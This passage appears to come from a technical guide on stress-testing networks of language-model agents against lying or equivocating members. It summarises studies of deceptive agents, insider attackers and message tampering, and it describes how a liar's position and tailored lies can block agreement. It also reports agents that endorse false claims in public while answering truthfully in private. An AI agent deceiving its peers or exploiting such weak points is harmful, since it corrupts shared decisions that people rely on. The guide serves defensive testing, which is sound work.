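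## Testing a network before relying on it

Even if code runs the filter exactly as the theorem requires, a deployed network can fail if its links differ from the planned graph, messages arrive late, or models respond badly to the messages they receive. Experiments with language agents show that the shape of the network can greatly change the outcome when a member misleads the others, but almost none of these experiments involve equivocation.

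### A game in which one liar can block everyone

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, had four language agents play a Stag Hunt. In each of five rounds, every agent broadcast one word and then chose to hunt stag or hare. An agent that chose stag earned 10 points if all four did and nothing otherwise, while an agent that chose hare always earned 3. Three line-ups of models each played twelve set-ups 20 times, for a total of 720 games. The main line-up was Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024.

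The liar was a broadcasting liar, a script that said "stag" to everyone and then hunted hare. One hare hunter is enough to spoil the hunt, so no arrangement of links could have let the honest agents outvote the liar. The game instead measures how long the honest agents kept trusting. When all agents could read every word, honest agents chose stag 89% of the time without a liar and 50% with one.

In tests without a liar, El Mir and colleagues also limited whose words each agent could read. In the ring, each agent read only its two neighbours' words. In the star, the centre read everyone's words and the others read only the centre's. The table shows how often agents chose stag.

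| Who reads whose words | Prompt describes who can read what | Prompt doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 82% | 100% |
| Ring | 35% | 100% |
| Star | 24% | 88% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapsed because agents worried about what they couldn't see, rather than because they lacked information. That is plausible, but the prompts also differed in other ways. The prompt that described the limits also asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompt left out the number of players and hid the past actions of players who were out of view. Even when everyone could read everything, the wording made a difference of 18 percentage points.

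In the star, honest agents chose stag 13% of the time when the liar was at the centre and 28% when it was at the edge. El Mir and colleagues attribute this to edge agents having no way to check what a lying centre says. A simpler explanation may be that the three honest agents include the centre, which reads everything, only when the liar is at the edge. If edge agents chose stag 13% of the time and an honest centre 56%, regardless of whether or where there was a liar, the averages would be close to the observed 13% and 28%, and to the 24% observed with no liar. This assumes that these games also used the prompt that described the limits.

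### Hierarchies, flat teams and chains

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six existing team designs, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in chains.

This ranking may have little to do with the links between agents. In the hierarchies, several agents worked on the same question and another compared their answers, whereas in the chains the faulty agent wrote the code. One of the two chains and one of the two flat teams worked only on code, the task on which performance fell most. The teams had two to five agents, and one "flat" team was a pair. Agents sent each other direct messages, so different recipients could have received different errors, but Huang and colleagues did not set out to test this.

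*When Messages Go Wrong* gives a very different ranking, using newer models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its experiments damaged messages between agents instead of corrupting an agent. Across more than 15,000 faults, the flat design completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the hierarchy. This hierarchy had a supervisor and only one worker, so there was no other worker to compare it with. The flat design was the chain with one extra link, which carried the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the final decision.

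That link explains the result. When the worker's message to the verifier was lost, the evidence still arrived by the other route, and the success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than in the chain. When the fault came before the worker had sent its evidence, it affected both routes equally, and the difference was under one point. Names such as "flat" and "hierarchical" are therefore poor guides to reliability, and counting the separate routes from the evidence to the deciding agent is more useful.

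Zheng and colleagues tried their group of six weak agents and one stronger one on six shapes. The models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3 8B, are now very old, and the paper describes no lies tailored to recipients. In the tests where probes estimated each agent's confidence, one agent in seven started with the right answer. After the agents had exchanged answers, the number that were right depended on the shape:

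| Shape | Agents with the right answer, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Complete graph | 7 |
| Star, strong agent at the centre | 7 |
| Tree, layered graph or random graph | 4 |
| Chain | 3 |
| Star, strong agent at the edge | 2 |

The counts were the same for mathematics and safety questions. In the complete graph, both stars and the chain (if the strong agent wasn't at the end), each count equals the number of neighbours the strong agent had, plus one for the agent itself. The right answer seems to have spread only to those neighbours, so the counts mostly reflect how many there were.

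*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) found that the network's shape made no consistent difference. Three of the five agents were adversaries, and a trusted coordinator gave more weight to agents with a good record. Agents linked at random did better than agents linked in a chain in six of twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. The agents ran small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

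### Larger networks

Agents can fail to coordinate in a large network even when none of them lies. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and Tönshoff, 2025) tested groups of up to 100 agents that could message only their neighbours. Its five tasks include electing a leader and reaching consensus, according to *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), which reuses the benchmark. Some leading models of mid-2025 did well in small networks but worse as the networks grew. A successful trial with eight agents is therefore weak evidence that eighty would succeed.

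The position of the liars can matter as much as their number. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents choosing between two words, using behaviour measured from four older models, including GPT-4o. Once everyone had settled on one word, the researchers added agents that always said the other. In the network where the number of links per agent varied most, overturning the choice typically took 3% of the population if the added agents had the most links, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest links. The added agents said the same word to everyone, so this experiment doesn't cover equivocation either.

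### The combination nobody seems to have tested

No published test of language agents appears to have let a liar tell different peers different things on graphs both above and below a robustness condition. A few come close:

- Anand and Pappas tested one graph on both sides of its limit, but with liars that broadcast.
- Lee and colleagues tested neither equivocation nor a graph below their threshold.
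- *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* lists equivocation among the attacks to withstand, but relies on its broadcast procedure to prevent it.
- *When Messages Go Wrong* sometimes damaged the copy of the evidence sent to the verifier but not the copy sent to the final agent, as if the worker had equivocated. Only one agent made the decision, so there was no group to split.

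In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) tested attacks below and above a related threshold. They sent each message by five routes and accepted the version that most routes delivered. An attacker who controlled one or two routes never succeeded, and one who controlled three or more always did. The sender and receiver were honest, and all the tampered routes carried the same false text. Lun and colleagues point out that the result follows directly from the rule, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. An acceptance test for a graph should also confirm that the software works before language models are involved.

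### An acceptance test with two graphs and two liars

A designer can run the missing experiment on their own network. It requires a graph that meets the condition and one that narrowly fails it, along with a lying agent that tells every other agent the same thing and one that tells them different things.

For F = 1, two versions of the network with two groups of four agents, from the discussion of filtering, make a suitable pair. The version with 18 links withstands an equivocator, while the version with 17, which lacks the link between agents 3 and 8, withstands only a broadcasting liar. The graphs should differ by as few links as possible because extra links can also spread errors, as Niu and colleagues found.

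Suppose agent 1 is the liar. The other three agents in its group start at 0, and those in the other group start at 10. The table shows how long the honest agents take to come within 0.1 of one another when ordinary code runs the W-MSR filter with equal weights.

| What agent 1 sends | 17 links | 18 links |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to everyone | About 70 rounds | About 20 rounds |
| −5 to its own group, 15 to the other | Never | About 40 rounds |

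Only an equivocator on the weaker graph should prevent agreement. If the coded agents produce a different pattern, there is a mistake in the graph or the software. The designer should run the code first because, as the table shows, a limit of 50 rounds would make the broadcasting liar on 17 links appear to prevent agreement, even though agreement is guaranteed if the agents continue.

Random trials could easily miss the weakness. In the 17-link network, an equivocator can block agreement only if it is agent 1 or agent 6, the two agents with the most links. A randomly placed equivocator is in one of those positions a quarter of the time, and even then it can block agreement only if the starting values differ between the groups. The test should therefore try the equivocator in every position, with starting values and lies that exploit the weakest division the robustness check can find.

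The designer can then replace the coded honest agents with the real ones and keep the liar scripted, so that its messages are known exactly. The designer should also test both graphs without a liar, because language agents often fail to agree even when everyone is honest. These tests should use the prompts intended for deployment, since a sentence about hidden messages may have been enough to change the result of the Stag Hunt.

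| Result with the real agents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the equivocator on the weaker graph prevents agreement | The network behaves as the theory predicts |
| Runs fail even without a liar | The models, the prompts or the time limit |
| The equivocator also succeeds on the stronger graph | A missing link, more than one faulty agent, or honest agents not following the rule |
| Nothing prevents agreement, even on the weaker graph | The lies didn't arrive as intended, or the agents share information through a link that isn't in the drawing |

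The last result means that the test did not work as designed, even though it may look like the best outcome. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, 318 of 16,200 planned faults never took effect, usually because the run ended first, and the analysis left them out. An acceptance test should likewise check each recipient's log to confirm that the lie arrived.

A scripted liar is also weaker than one that adapts. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that three honest GPT-4o agents agreed in 95% of runs without an attacker, 86% with an attacker that was only prompted, and 83% with a trained one. Those attackers broadcast their messages, so the figures don't measure how well a trained equivocator would do.

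### Telling failures apart

The test should record three kinds of failure separately, because a single success rate doesn't show why runs failed. In a stall, the honest agents haven't all decided when time runs out. In a split, they have all decided, but on different answers. The third kind is an agreed wrong answer, where they all choose the same incorrect one. Berdoz and colleagues counted invalid outcomes separately, so they could report that most of their failures were stalls.

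When a run stalls, the agents' values in each round help identify the cause. If the values are still converging, the agents may only need more rounds. If the values have stopped converging and the agents fall into two groups with few links between them, the graph is probably the cause. If messages are missing, the designer should check the deadlines. If the values already match but some agents won't vote to stop, the problem is in the stopping rule or the prompt.

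When two honest agents in a voting system reach different answers (a split), the designer can compare their lists of votes. A difference between the lists suggests that an equivocating agent got the two to accept different votes from it, or that the software lost or altered a message. If the lists match, the agents counted them differently, perhaps because they used different tie-breaking rules or had the model do the counting. In a filtering system, a stall can become a split if agents stop after a fixed number of rounds and act on values that haven't converged.

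When honest agents agree on a wrong answer within the range of their starting answers, the graph is rarely the cause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between agents that start with the same error because they share a model or similar prompts, and agents that conform to an apparent majority. Recording each agent's answer before any messages are sent helps to tell these cases apart. If most honest agents were already wrong, the designer needs different models or better evidence. If most were right and changed their answers, the discussion caused the error, and having agents commit to their answers before it begins may help.

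Agents may also agree in public without changing their minds. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), researchers detected this by asking every agent the factual question in a separate call after each round and hiding the reply from the others. Some agents endorsed a false claim in the chat but still gave the true answer in private, while others did the reverse. An acceptance test can use the same check, as long as the private replies don't enter the agents' later prompts.

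Successful runs need checking too. In one set of flat-team runs in *When Messages Go Wrong*, every run ended correctly, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted faulty evidence and the second route prevented a wrong result. Recording only final answers would not have shown how much the team depended on that route.

### How many runs are enough

Ten successes in ten runs are less reassuring than they look. With the Wilson interval, the method Anand and Pappas use, the 95% lower limit on the true success rate after n runs without a failure is

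$$\frac{n}{n + 3.84}.$$

| Runs, all successful | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 30 | 89% |
| 73 | 95% |
| 381 | 99% |

Small samples also make it hard to compare graphs. Seven successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate from 40% to 89%, which overlaps with the range for ten successes in ten runs.

The formula assumes the runs are independent. Thirty repeats of one question at temperature 0 may give little more information than one run, so the runs should vary the question and the starting values. The limit also applies only to the kinds of lie included in the test. An attacker who finds a better lie can do much more damage than you would expect from the success rate.

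A full test runs two kinds of liar and a liar-free control on each of two graphs. With 73 runs of each of these six combinations, that makes 438 runs. If eight agents each call their model once per run and code does the rest, the test takes at most 3,504 calls. If the models write a new answer in each of 100 rounds, it takes about 350,000. If that is too many, a designer can first test every position and lie with coded agents, then use language models only on the cases that came closest to failing.

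The results apply to the models tested. In El Mir and colleagues' four-player games, GPT-4o always permanently stopped cooperating after a betrayal, but in groups of five and six it did so less than half the time. Changing the model or group size is a good reason to run the test again.

### Whether the real links match the drawing

All these results depend on the agents being linked the way the designer thinks they are. Software can remove a link by cutting old messages from a prompt, or add one through a shared file, a common memory or a search tool. For example, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents shared a message board, an unplanned link that the evaluator METR investigated in August 2026.

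To check the links, the designer can give each agent a different random string to include in its first message. After one round, before any agent can relay a message, the designer searches the text each model received. If S's string appears in A's prompt, there is a working link from S to A. The eight-agent network has 56 possible one-way links, and the 18-link drawing contains 36 of them, so strings should arrive over those 36 links and not over the other 20.

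A missing string means that the graph is weaker than planned. An unexpected one can also be a problem, because the extra connection may give an honest agent a second faulty neighbour. The designer should repeat the search during longer runs, since agents may start using a shared file only later. Strings that travel further than the procedure allows then point to a hidden channel. The search can't find channels that the logs don't cover, so the designer should also list every tool and folder that two agents can both write to or read from.

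Links that look separate can also fail together. Lun and colleagues show that the number of routes matters less than how many of them could fail at once. Five routes through one provider offer no protection if that provider is compromised, but five routes split two, two and one among three providers survive the loss of any one provider. Their experiment ran all five routes through a single backend, so it did not test whether routes that look separate are in fact separate.

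If two of the three paths between a pair of agents run through the same company's server, whoever controls that server can alter two of the three copies of a relayed message. The designer should therefore recompute the network's connectivity, treating each server that can alter messages and all the agents that depend on it as a single point of failure.
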